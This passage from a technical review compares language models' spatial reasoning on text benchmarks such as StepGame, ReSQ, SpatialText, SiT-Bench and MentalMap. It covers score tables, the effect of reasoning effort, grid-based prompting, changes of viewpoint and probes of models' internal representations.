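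From k = 4 onwards, Llama 3.1 70B scores within about five points of a model that can't combine relations at all. GPT-5.1 never scores far above a model that fails at four hops. A mixture of partial successes and one-hop errors could produce the same totals, so these comparisons don't prove that either model has such a sharp limit. Still, they mean that a score of 58% at k = 10 isn't evidence of long chains of reasoning. With 125 questions per level, GPT-5.1's scores also have a margin of error of up to nine points, so its apparent recovery between k = 9 and k = 10 is probably noise.

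Rajpal and colleagues also had the models cite the sentences that supported each answer. For GPT-5.1, the number of sentences cited had a correlation of −0.60 with answering correctly, compared with −0.40 for k. How much of the story the model uses is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the question's k label.

The decline also occurs outside spatial reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models on chains of general facts, written into the prompt under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. With reasoning switched off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron each answered at least 94% of questions correctly at up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two scored at chance level.

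### Are human descriptions now easier than templates?

This depends on the templated stories used for comparison. ReSQ questions need at most two stated relations, so StepGame at k = 1 and k = 2 is the closest match in depth. All figures in this table are corrected for guessing.

| Model | StepGame, k = 1 and 2 | ReSQ | StepGame, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
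| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

For all three models, human-written text is clearly harder than templated stories of similar depth. It is easier than the longest templated stories, though for GPT-5.1 the difference is barely larger than chance would produce. ReSQ is about as hard as StepGame at k = 6 or 7 for GPT-5.1, and at k = 2 or 3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The order of scores across the datasets has changed since BERT. After fine-tuning on each dataset, BERT had a corrected score of 0.25 on StepGame at k = 10 and 0.14 on ReSQ. Fine-tuning gave BERT thousands of StepGame questions to learn from, which the newer models didn't have.

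Part of the gap at similar depth comes from ReSQ's answers, since even people score only 0.81 after correction. The rest probably comes more from common knowledge than from composition.

### The effect of reasoning effort

A serious limitation of the GPT-5.1 scores is that Rajpal and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to "none", so it didn't work through each problem before answering. The Qwen3 models ran in their reasoning mode, and the Llama models don't have one.

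Another experiment shows how much this setting can matter. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues later extended their 2024 paper, *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, to GPT-5, which they tested on 1,000 StepGame questions at each of three levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| GPT-5 setting | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort, no examples | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.5 |
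| Minimal effort, examples with answers only | 45.1 | 40.1 | 29.6 |
| Minimal effort, examples with written steps | 69.3 | 76.9 | 60.5 |
| Medium effort, no examples | 89.1 | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Medium effort, with a symbolic solver | 89.2 | 93.8 | 88.1 |

At k = 10, the same model scores 27.5% or 81.4% depending on one setting. Examples helped only when they showed the steps.

GPT-5's scores at medium effort understate its performance, because these questions seem to come from the uncorrected StepGame. The solver's scores almost exactly match those of Yang and colleagues' solver, which lost marks almost only where the dataset was wrong. If a correct reader can score at most about 88% at k = 10, GPT-5 got about 92% of the attainable marks there. At k = 3, it got essentially all of them.

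GPT-5 managed this with a prompt that explained clock positions and compass points but didn't mention that all steps on the grid have the same length. Most answers at these depths depend on that convention, so GPT-5 must have applied it without being told. The list of possible answers may have helped, because it included "overlap", which makes little sense unless distances can cancel out.

Long templated chains are therefore mainly a problem for models that answer immediately or reason less well than GPT-5. Even in its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B scored only 49.8% at k = 10.

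Neither paper tested GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 on ReSQ with reasoning switched on, so it isn't clear whether human descriptions would again be harder. Zhang and colleagues' results on CLUTRR, the crowd-written family narratives, suggest they might be, since GPT-5 at medium effort scored 73.2%, well below its StepGame scores. But CLUTRR isn't about space, offers 24 possible answers and has errors of its own.

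### Yes/no and find-relation questions

GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B both answer about 75% of SpaRTUN's yes/no (YN) questions correctly. But on its find-relation (FR) questions, GPT-5.1 gets nearly twice as many right as Llama.

Neither question type is harder for every model. After the correction for guessing, GPT-5.1 does better on FR questions (0.58) than on YN questions (0.47), while Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B do much worse on FR than on YN. Qwen3-32B's ten-point lead over GPT-5.1 on the YN questions is larger than chance would explain. Its written reasoning may have helped it to check "all" and "any", but it still finished 15 points behind GPT-5.1 on the FR questions. Some of SpaRTUN's YN answers are also doubtful because the dataset uses "a" and "all" loosely.

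FR scores also depend heavily on the marking rule. Rajpal and colleagues required the exact set of relations, while Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer containing at least one correct relation. Under the more lenient rule, GPT-4o scored 81.6% and Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 70B, scored 65.0%. A model that listed every relation each time would score 100%. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5.1, which scored 63.68% under the strict rule.

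SpaRTUN's awkward references seem to matter less for GPT-5.1 than for the other models. Rajpal and colleagues gave each question difficulty scores for its features. The table shows how these scores correlate with correct answers, so a negative number means that the feature is associated with more errors.

| Feature of the SpaRTUN question | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference difficulty | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
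| Hard wording | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Chain length | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.21 |

Li and colleagues objected that SpaRTUN tests whether a reader can work out which of several similar objects, such as apples, is meant. The results for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B fit that objection. For GPT-5.1, the length of the chain predicted errors better. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the wording and coreference, so these scores depend on how accurate its judgements were.

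### Do the three benchmarks rank models alike?

GPT-5.1 ranks first, Qwen3-32B second and Llama 3.1 70B third on all three datasets. With only three models, this is weak evidence that the datasets test the same skill. Two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six, and almost any test of general ability would produce this order. The ReSQ ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-5.1 answered only 14 more questions correctly than Qwen3-32B, which answered 20 more than Llama 3.1 70B, and both gaps are within the margin of error.

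The overall pattern holds when the three smaller models are included. Where the order of two models changes between datasets, the gap between them is small on at least one. But five of the six models come from two families, and Llama 3.1 8B comes last on everything, which makes the rankings look more consistent.

Qwen3-8B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 14.5 points on StepGame but trails it by 1.5 points on ReSQ, which uses descriptions of photographs. Qwen3-8B is much smaller, but it writes out its reasoning, which should help it follow StepGame's chains of relations. Llama 3.1 70B probably encodes more information about rooms and streets. Choosing the model with the higher StepGame score would not have improved results on ReSQ.

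ReSQ also separates the models less. GPT-5.1 leads Llama 3.1 70B by 30 points on StepGame and by fewer than six on ReSQ.

### Turning a story into a grid

Rajpal and colleagues asked whether models reason better from a drawing made of text. One StepGame story in the paper places P to the lower right of V, E above V, X to the lower left of P, Y to the upper left of C, and Y to the right of X. The question is where E is relative to Y. Qwen3-8B answered "above", but E is above and to the left of Y.

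The grid method works like this:

1. The model goes through the story one sentence at a time and extracts relations, such as above(E, V). For SpaRTUN, it makes a second pass with the two previous sentences in view, to sort out which object each phrase refers to.
2. A Python program places the objects in rows and columns. It marks relations that a flat grid can't show with tags such as "#behind", and uses brackets for boxes and their contents.
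3. In the pruned version, the model picks the objects that matter for the question and the program removes the rest.
4. The model answers the question from the grid.

For this story, the full grid is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | E | | |
| Row 2 | V | | |
| Row 3 | | P | |
| Row 4 | X | Y | |
| Row 5 | | | C |

E is in a higher row than Y and further left, so the answer is "upper left". Qwen3-8B got this right from the grid.

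By this point, the program has combined the relations and the model only has to compare two positions, so a high score with a grid is not evidence that the model can compose relations. The method is close to the earlier pipelines with a symbolic solver, except that a language model reads the answer from the grid.

### Why the gain is uneven

The table shows how many points each model gained with a pruned grid compared with plain text. For ReSQ, the researchers had a language model draw the grid instead of using the Python program, and tried both GPT-5.1 and the model under test.

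| Model | StepGame | SpaRTUN | ReSQ, grid by GPT-5.1 | ReSQ, own grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +13.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +17.1 | +8.2 | +5.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +42.0 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |

GPT-5.1 gains about 14 points on StepGame. On ReSQ, it scores highest with the full grid, at 85.41%. That is 2.8 points (17 questions) more than with plain text, a difference within the margin of error.

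The paper reports that Qwen3-32B gained up to 5% on ReSQ when it used grids drawn by GPT-5.1. With its own grids, it did no better than with plain text, so the improvement seems to come from the stronger model's interpretation of the description.

On StepGame, the grid method helped GPT-5.1 only on longer stories. It lowered the model's score from 99% to 92% at k = 1 and raised it from 58% to 84% at k = 10. The comparison also favours the grid because GPT-5.1 used an average of about 15,700 tokens per question with it, and 249 with plain text. Given GPT-5's results at medium effort, letting GPT-5.1 use some of those tokens for reasoning might have helped as much.

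Rajpal and colleagues also tested where the difficulty lies in each dataset by giving two models the correct relations, either as a list or as a full grid, so that the models did not have to extract them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Plain text | Correct relations, list | Correct relations, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, StepGame | 44.7 | 45.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, StepGame | 67.0 | 72.0 | 100.0 |
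| Llama 3.1 70B, SpaRTUN | 55.8 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, SpaRTUN | 68.9 | 84.1 | 89.1 |

A perfect list of relations did not improve Llama 3.1 70B's score on StepGame, so its errors there did not come from misreading the sentences. It couldn't find the chain of relations or add up the steps, and a grid does both. On SpaRTUN, the list alone raised Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points, which suggests that the model had been misreading sentences. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 65% of SpaRTUN questions correctly even with a perfect grid, so it must also have had trouble with the tags and nested boxes.

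Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they extracted the relations and then gave GPT-4o only the path between the two objects. It scored 48.7% on StepGame at k = 10, up from 37.7% with the whole story, so finding the path accounts for only some of the difficulty. A solver that worked from relations GPT-4o had extracted scored 86.3%.

### Extraction errors and false directions

Errors in the extracted relations limit the grid's accuracy. Extraction F1 was 94.3 to 95.0 on StepGame, depending on the model, but only 77.5 to 87.5 on SpaRTUN. Extraction was much more accurate one sentence at a time. When Qwen3-32B extracted all of a story's relations at once, its F1 was 69.0 on StepGame and 60.0 on SpaRTUN.

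The 95% accuracy on single StepGame relations is enough to explain most of the errors that remain with a grid. A model with that accuracy that needs every relation on the path should score about 82% at k = 10, given the mix of path lengths. The three large models scored between 78% and 84% at k = 10 with pruned grids.

Grids cause an additional problem on SpaRTUN because they have to give every object a position. A story may say that an apple is in a box without saying where in the box, but the program still has to choose a row for it. When Rajpal and colleagues built SpaRTUN grids from the correct relations, the grids kept over 99% of those relations, but about 9% of the relations that could be read off the grids weren't in the original set.

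In one SpaRTUN story, box one contains box two, and box two covers an orange apple. The question is where the apple is relative to box one, and the correct answer is inside, without touching the edge. In the full grid, the apple was in a lower row than the heading for box one. Qwen3-32B answered that the apple was both inside and below the box, and was marked wrong because of the extra direction.

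ReSQ descriptions often omit information needed to answer the questions. One question asks whether a house with red roof tiles is below the tiles. Qwen3-32B incorrectly answered "no" when given the plain text or the full grid, because both treat the house and its tiles as one object. It correctly answered "yes" when given the pruned grid, but that grid contained only one entry, "light brown house with red rooftiles", so the model must have used background knowledge about roofs rather than the layout.

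### Misreadings are harder to repair than broken chains

Rajpal and colleagues also built a policy that chooses between plain text and the grid for each question. It keeps the plain-text answer only if the question seems simple and the answer seems trustworthy. One test of trustworthiness is whether the model gives the same answer when shown only the sentences it cited.

They then looked at what happened to plain-text errors on 250 StepGame questions. A GPT-based classifier gave each error one or more labels. The table covers only the errors that the policy sent to the grid, and shows the share that the grid corrected.

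| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to combine relations correctly | 80.6% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Misread wording, such as clock positions | 59.5% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Diagonal answer reduced to one direction | 42.9% | 40.0% | 36.4% |

Broken chains were easier to repair than misread wording for all three models, and for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The groups are small, and the first two rows for GPT-5.1 are based on only about 36 and 42 errors. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B contradict each other because they show 10.2% of all its errors repaired, but about half or more in every category.

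The program can combine the relations for a model that reads each sentence correctly but loses track of the chain, but a model that misreads a sentence will probably put the same mistake into the grid. Faulty extraction caused 82% of the misread-wording errors that remained when GPT-5.1 used a grid.

The labels may not be fully reliable. The classifier found misread wording in 62.5% of GPT-5.1's errors, yet GPT-5.1 answered 99% of k = 1 questions correctly, so it can understand nearly every StepGame sentence on its own. Either it misreads sentences more often in longer stories, or the classifier used this label too freely.

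StepGame's wording is also simpler than that of human descriptions. If a grid does little to correct misreadings on StepGame, it is unlikely to correct many on ReSQ, which is consistent with the small gains.

GPT-5.1 fails on different questions with plain text than with grids. It scored between about 68% and 77% on SpaRTUN with plain text, with grids or with the policy, but at least one of plain text and the grid was right on 91.0% of the questions. This suggests that a better policy could score much higher. The 91.0% overstates the possible gain, though, because more than half of the questions are yes/no, and two independent guesses at a yes/no question include the right answer 75% of the time.

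### Training exposure and newer models

All three datasets were public years before these models appeared, so the models may have seen the questions and answers during training. The StepGame results suggest they hadn't memorised many of the answers, because every model's accuracy fell steeply as k increased, and a memorised answer is no harder to recall for a long story than for a short one.

ReSQ does not allow this check, because it has only 610 test questions, nearly all the recent models score in a narrow range, and chain length cannot be varied. Testing the models on new questions, written in the same way about new photographs, would show whether they still score as well.

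GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and developers have released considerably stronger models since. GPT-5 at medium effort already came fairly close to the highest score possible on the uncorrected StepGame, so the dataset probably poses little remaining difficulty for newer models. Models also have little room left to improve on ReSQ. GPT-5.1's best score is within about five points of the human score, and the human score is based on only 100 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

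## SpatialText, SiT-Bench and MentalMap: newer tests of scene descriptions

Three text-only benchmarks from 2026, SpatialText, SiT-Bench and MentalMap, offer alternatives to ReSQ, with new scene descriptions and many more kinds of question. They emphasise viewpoint, which older benchmarks mostly kept fixed. Even RoomSpace, which can describe a room as seen from the door, never has the viewer turn around.

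### Frames of reference and a change of viewpoint

Linguists distinguish three frames of reference. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, the paper that introduces MentalMap, give an example of each:

| Frame | What fixes the direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | a viewer | The cup is to my left |
| Absolute | the compass | The cup is to the north |
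| Intrinsic | an object's own front | The cup is in front of the toaster |

When the viewer turns, relative directions change and the other two stay the same. If you stand in the middle of a kitchen, facing north, with the sink ahead of you and the fridge on your right, and then turn to face the fridge, the sink will be on your left.

1. Convert the first view to compass bearings, measured clockwise from north. The sink is at 0° and the fridge is at 90°.
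2. You now face the fridge, so your heading is 90°.
3. Subtract the heading from the sink's bearing. 0° − 90° = −90°, a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the sink is on your left.

Here the meaning of "left" changes while the positions stay fixed, which requires a different kind of step from those in StepGame, where a model adds up positions using a single meaning of "left".

### SpatialText: human and generated descriptions in one benchmark

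*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark with two parts. For the first, annotators described 100 photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms, and the researchers wrote 485 questions about the descriptions. For the second, a Java program placed coloured shapes in blocks, described them and computed the answers from their coordinates. This second part closely resembles SpartQA and has the same four question types.

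The human descriptions are less spontaneous than those in ReSQ, because the annotators had to use assigned frames of reference. Egocentric descriptions use the orientation of a viewer or an object, allocentric ones use compass directions or fixed landmarks, and hybrid ones mix the two. One hybrid example places something "at the 3 o'clock direction on the east side", which few people would say unprompted.

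Seven models, all with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, were tested on both parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column combines the results for the four settings of the generated part, which Jiang and colleagues report separately.

| Model | Human descriptions | Generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-Embedded-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.2 | 45.9 |
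| Gemma-3-12B | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.0 | 30.9 |

The human text isn't consistently harder or easier than the generated text. Four models score about the same on both, Qwen3-8B does better on the generated text, and Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B do better on the human text. The models rank similarly on the two parts, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but most pairs of tests would produce similar rankings for models that differ this much in ability.

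Scores depend more on the kind of question than on who wrote the text. On the generated part, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 242 of 392 questions about which block contains an object, but only 48 of 400 find-relation (FR) questions. The questions in the human-written part are quite different, including where someone could walk and what they could see, so the total score on that part can't be used to measure how much harder or easier natural wording makes the same question.

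Jiang and colleagues also varied whether a generated description gives enough information to reconstruct the whole scene. They report that complete descriptions often led to worse results, and suggest that these descriptions overwhelmed the models. But only four of the seven models fit this pattern, one by less than a point. Qwen3-8B, the best of the seven, did better with complete descriptions (82%) than with incomplete ones (75%).

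With incomplete descriptions, all seven models got fewer yes/no (YN) questions right, but six got more FR questions right. Gemma-2-9B's correct answers rose from 21 to 76 out of 200 on FR questions and fell from 112 to 84 on YN questions. A simpler explanation is that some relations in these scenes can't be determined. That adds a third possible answer to a yes/no question, but it may make an FR question easier, because "unknown" is a shorter answer than a full set of relations.

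### What SpatialText shows about viewpoint

Egocentric descriptions were harder than allocentric (compass) ones. On questions about where objects were, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each got 50 of 56 right from allocentric descriptions and 12 of 28 from egocentric ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much larger and was tested only on the human part. Twenty-eight questions is a small sample, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

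Some of it could come from ambiguity. "To the left of the bed" can mean the left of someone lying in it or of someone facing it from the foot, which are opposite sides. Jiang and colleagues report a guessing baseline of 25% but no human score, so it isn't clear how often people would agree with the official answers.

One recurring error is easier to interpret. When asked which way a person's left side points if they lie on their back with their head to the north, models tend to answer west, as they would for someone facing north. The correct answer is east. A person standing and facing south has east on their left, and if they fall backwards, their head lands to the north and their left side still points east.

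Jiang and colleagues' scores support a milder claim than their conclusion that changes of perspective are a critical weakness of current models. None of the 117 perspective questions uses an egocentric description, so the fair comparison is with location questions about allocentric and hybrid descriptions.

| Model | Location questions | Perspective questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.3% | 86.3% |
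| Qwen3-8B | 76.5% | 62.4% |
| OpenPangu-Embedded-7B | 75.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 34.2% |

Changing perspective cost some of the small models 10 to 14 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 nothing.

### SiT-Bench: captions instead of pictures

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, created realistic scenes differently, by replacing the pictures in visual datasets with text. The datasets covered streets, rooms, floor plans, video-game scenes, Lego models and hands holding objects. The resulting benchmark, SiT-Bench, has 3,892 questions in five categories and 17 subtasks.

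Models wrote much of the benchmark. For some scenes, vision-language models (which take both images and text) wrote the captions and questions. For the rest, the researchers kept questions from existing visual benchmarks and converted the images into dense descriptions. DeepSeek-R1 then checked each item and rejected those whose captions left out a needed object, gave the answer away or allowed several answers. Human experts reviewed the remaining items alongside DeepSeek-R1's explanations. This should remove many broken questions, but it may also have removed valid ones that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't solve.

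In a typical item, the model reads four captions, one for each direction a camera faced, and has to work out how many motorcycles there are in total. The same motorcycle can appear at the right of one view and the left of the next, so the model has to match objects across captions. In one published attempt, Gemini 3 Flash matched the motorcycles across views and labelled four different ones, but left the fourth out of its final count and answered three.

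The table shows ten of the subtasks, in per cent. Qwen3-VL-32B appears twice, answering directly and after written reasoning.

| Subtask | Guessing | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B, direct | Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday spatial questions | 25 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| Motion of viewer or objects | 50 | 83.0 | 92.8 | 70.6 | 91.0 |
| Perspective shift | 25 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 30.8 | 59.5 |
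| Judging directions | 25 | 81.2 | 57.6 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Outdoor navigation | 12.5 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| Mental rotation | 25 | 68.0 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Counting across views | 25 | 73.4 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Hand and object contact | 25 | 71.5 | 27.8 | 45.3 | 33.5 |
| Scene layout | 25 | 80.0 | 44.5 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Drawing a map | – | 26.8 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| *All 17 subtasks* | 27.3 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 51.1 |

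Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall score of any model, 15 points below people. But the human participants were instructed to study the images, so the gap doesn't show how much better people are at reading descriptions. Nobody measured how well people do from the captions alone. If a caption omits a detail, a model could miss an answer that a person can see in the picture.

Some of the subtask scores look odd. On scene layout, GPT-4o got 11.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 13.5%, about half the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so these models must share a mistake or follow a different convention from the official answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and weak model that scored 30.5% overall, matched the human score of 95% on planning routes through floor plans. The questions in that subtask probably contain some clue that lets a model answer without working out the route.

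Models that also train on images did slightly better than related text-only models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.5%, compared with 42.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Guo and colleagues infer that seeing images improves a model's understanding of spatial language. That may be true, but the two models differ in more than image training. Captions written by vision-language models might also suit other vision-language models.

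### Where written reasoning helps

Guo and colleagues tested eight models with and without written reasoning, and seven scored higher overall with it. Qwen3-8B went from 37.9% to 45.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 37.1% to 43.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2's average time per question rose from under three seconds to more than three minutes.

The benefit varied widely between tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on perspective shift nearly doubled, but no model gained more than four points on mental rotation. Both tasks require a change of viewpoint. The gains may differ because a perspective shift often reduces to a few steps that are easy to put into words, like those in the kitchen example, while rotating a Lego model means keeping track of many parts at once.

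On questions about contact between hands and objects, all eight models did worse with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 29.5% to 13.3%, again well below chance. Reasoning at length about a brief caption may lead a model to infer details that the caption doesn't support, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

### MentalMap: levels and languages

Pan and colleagues based MentalMap on 100 houses from ProcTHOR, the program that also supplied RoomSpace's rooms. They wrote templates in English, professional translators put them into seven other languages, and native speakers corrected unnatural wording. The official answers come from the simulated house. Each model answers more than 47,000 questions, on six levels:

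- **L0:** facts about single objects.
- **L1:** relations to one reference object.
- **L2:** relations among several objects.
- **L3:** viewpoint and direction.
- **L4:** changes after one or more actions.
- **L5:** writing out the scene as a graph of objects and their containers, in a strict computer-readable format called JSON.

Pan and colleagues report, as their central finding, that no combination of model and language with an L0 score above 40% kept half of that score on L3, the viewpoint questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 89.2% on L0 in English and 26.4% on L3.

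Their published scores contain three exceptions to this large drop among about 60 such combinations. Llama-3.1-8B in Korean went from 41.4% to 29.4%, Gemma-2-9B in German from 42.4% to 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Arabic from 45.5% to 23.1%, just over half the starting score. All three started barely above the 40% threshold. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have no L0 scores, so the claim can't be checked for them.

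MentalMap also has a structured-text version, which requires much less sentence parsing. The table compares percentage scores on this version and the English one.

| Model | L0, English | L0, structured | L3, English | L3, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.2 | 94.7 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.8 | 100.0 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4 | 94.7 | 18.9 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7 | 92.9 | 13.7 | 19.7 |
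| Falcon3-10B | 63.5 | 99.3 | 16.4 | 4.0 |

Structured text raised scores on simple facts (L0) by at least 13 points for four of these five models, including a 36-point gain for Falcon3-10B. On viewpoint questions (L3), only Gemma-2-9B improved. Misread sentences therefore explain many of the L0 errors but few of the L3 errors. The choice of language also affected L0 more than L3. Averaged over nine models, L0 scores were 50.2% in the three European languages and 29.1% in Arabic, while L3 scores were 14.8% and 11.4%.

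### Problems with the viewpoint scores

L3 averages five tasks that behave differently, including a yes/no check on rotation consistency. SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest model, scored 100% on this check in Arabic and Thai and 0% in most of the other languages. A random guesser would get about half of these questions right in every language, so the results don't fit Pan and colleagues' description of the resulting L3 scores as a random baseline. A model that always gives the same answer can score 0% or 100% only if nearly all the official answers are also the same, or if the scoring program misreads some replies.

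Pan and colleagues recalculated L3 without this task. The score was still below half of L0 in 69 of 72 combinations, so the task didn't create the drop. But the task does make individual L3 scores hard to trust. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered directly in English, it scored 10.2% on L3, nearly all from the yes/no task. When the prompt asked it to reason first, it scored 42.7%. The 26.4% in the table is the average of the two.

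Step-by-step prompts lowered some models' scores. On L3, Qwen2.5-7B lost 16 points and GPT-4o lost 4. At L5 the main problem was the output format, since 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often after reasoning. Mistral-7B's share of valid outputs fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Invalid output may also explain some of the near-zero scores on SiT-Bench's map-drawing task, which requires structured output too.

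Pan and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language. The speakers scored 0% on L3 in all eight languages and about 41% on L4. Pan and colleagues conclude that viewpoint questions overload working memory in people as well as models when the scene is given only as text.

The pilot's scores of zero don't establish a human baseline. The participants couldn't take notes, the sample favoured harder items, and skipped questions counted as wrong. But the L3 sample included the yes/no task, on which guesses should have been right fairly often. The zeros therefore suggest that people skipped these questions or that the scoring rejected their answers. The pilot may still show that the questions are unpleasant to do in one's head.

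### How far the three agree

In all three benchmarks, models do best on facts that the text states outright, and most do worse when a question changes the viewpoint. The size of the drop differs between benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% of SpatialText's perspective questions right, but on SiT-Bench's perspective shift it got 33.1% when it answered directly and 47.3% with reasoning. For SpatialText, Jiang and colleagues asked about one room that a person had described, while for SiT-Bench, Guo and colleagues used scenes from driving and video-game datasets. The term "perspective taking" covers tasks too different for a score on one benchmark to predict the score on the other.

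None of the three papers reports scores on StepGame or SpartQA. The closest comparison comes from Rajpal and colleagues, who tested two of SiT-Bench's models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on StepGame. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B outscored Llama 3.1 8B by 39 points on StepGame and by 10 on SiT-Bench. Two models are too few to show whether the benchmarks measure the same skill, particularly when only one model has a reasoning mode.

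The tested models also don't represent current models well. SpatialText tests mostly small models, and apart from Gemini 3 Flash, few models in the three papers were near the frontier when the papers appeared. GPT-5's results on StepGame changed enormously with reasoning effort, so the low viewpoint scores may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Correct answers without a stable map

Jiang and colleagues take the errors as evidence that models rely on common word associations instead of building an internal picture of the scene, but wrong answers alone can't establish this. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models in the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B families while they answered spatial questions with a single token, which left no room for written reasoning.

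They trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict an object's position from the model's internal activity at each layer. They scored it with R², which is 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the average position and 1 if it is perfect. For questions that combine several relations, R² in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct peaked at 0.37 in the middle layers and dropped sharply before the output. The model still got 49% of these questions right, even though a linear probe could recover at best a rough and temporary record of where things were.

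The drop before the output is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may already have used the position by the final layers. When An and colleagues replaced activity in the middle layers with activity from a different position, the model's answers to questions about movement changed accordingly. Replacing it in the final layers had little effect.

Another result gives more direct evidence on whether there is one internal map. A single map of the scene should serve for combining relations, tracking a heading and following movements, but the features that carried spatial information overlapped by only 12% to 18% between these tasks. However, An and colleagues looked for the features at whichever layer worked best for each task, and comparing different layers could itself reduce the overlap.

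The probe found almost no information about headings at any layer, and the Qwen models' accuracy on headings was close to chance. The kitchen example needs a heading in its second step. An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it keeps such intermediate results in the text, where the model can read them again. The large gains on SiT-Bench's perspective shift fit that idea, but An and colleagues' own experiment couldn't test it because the models had to answer in one token.
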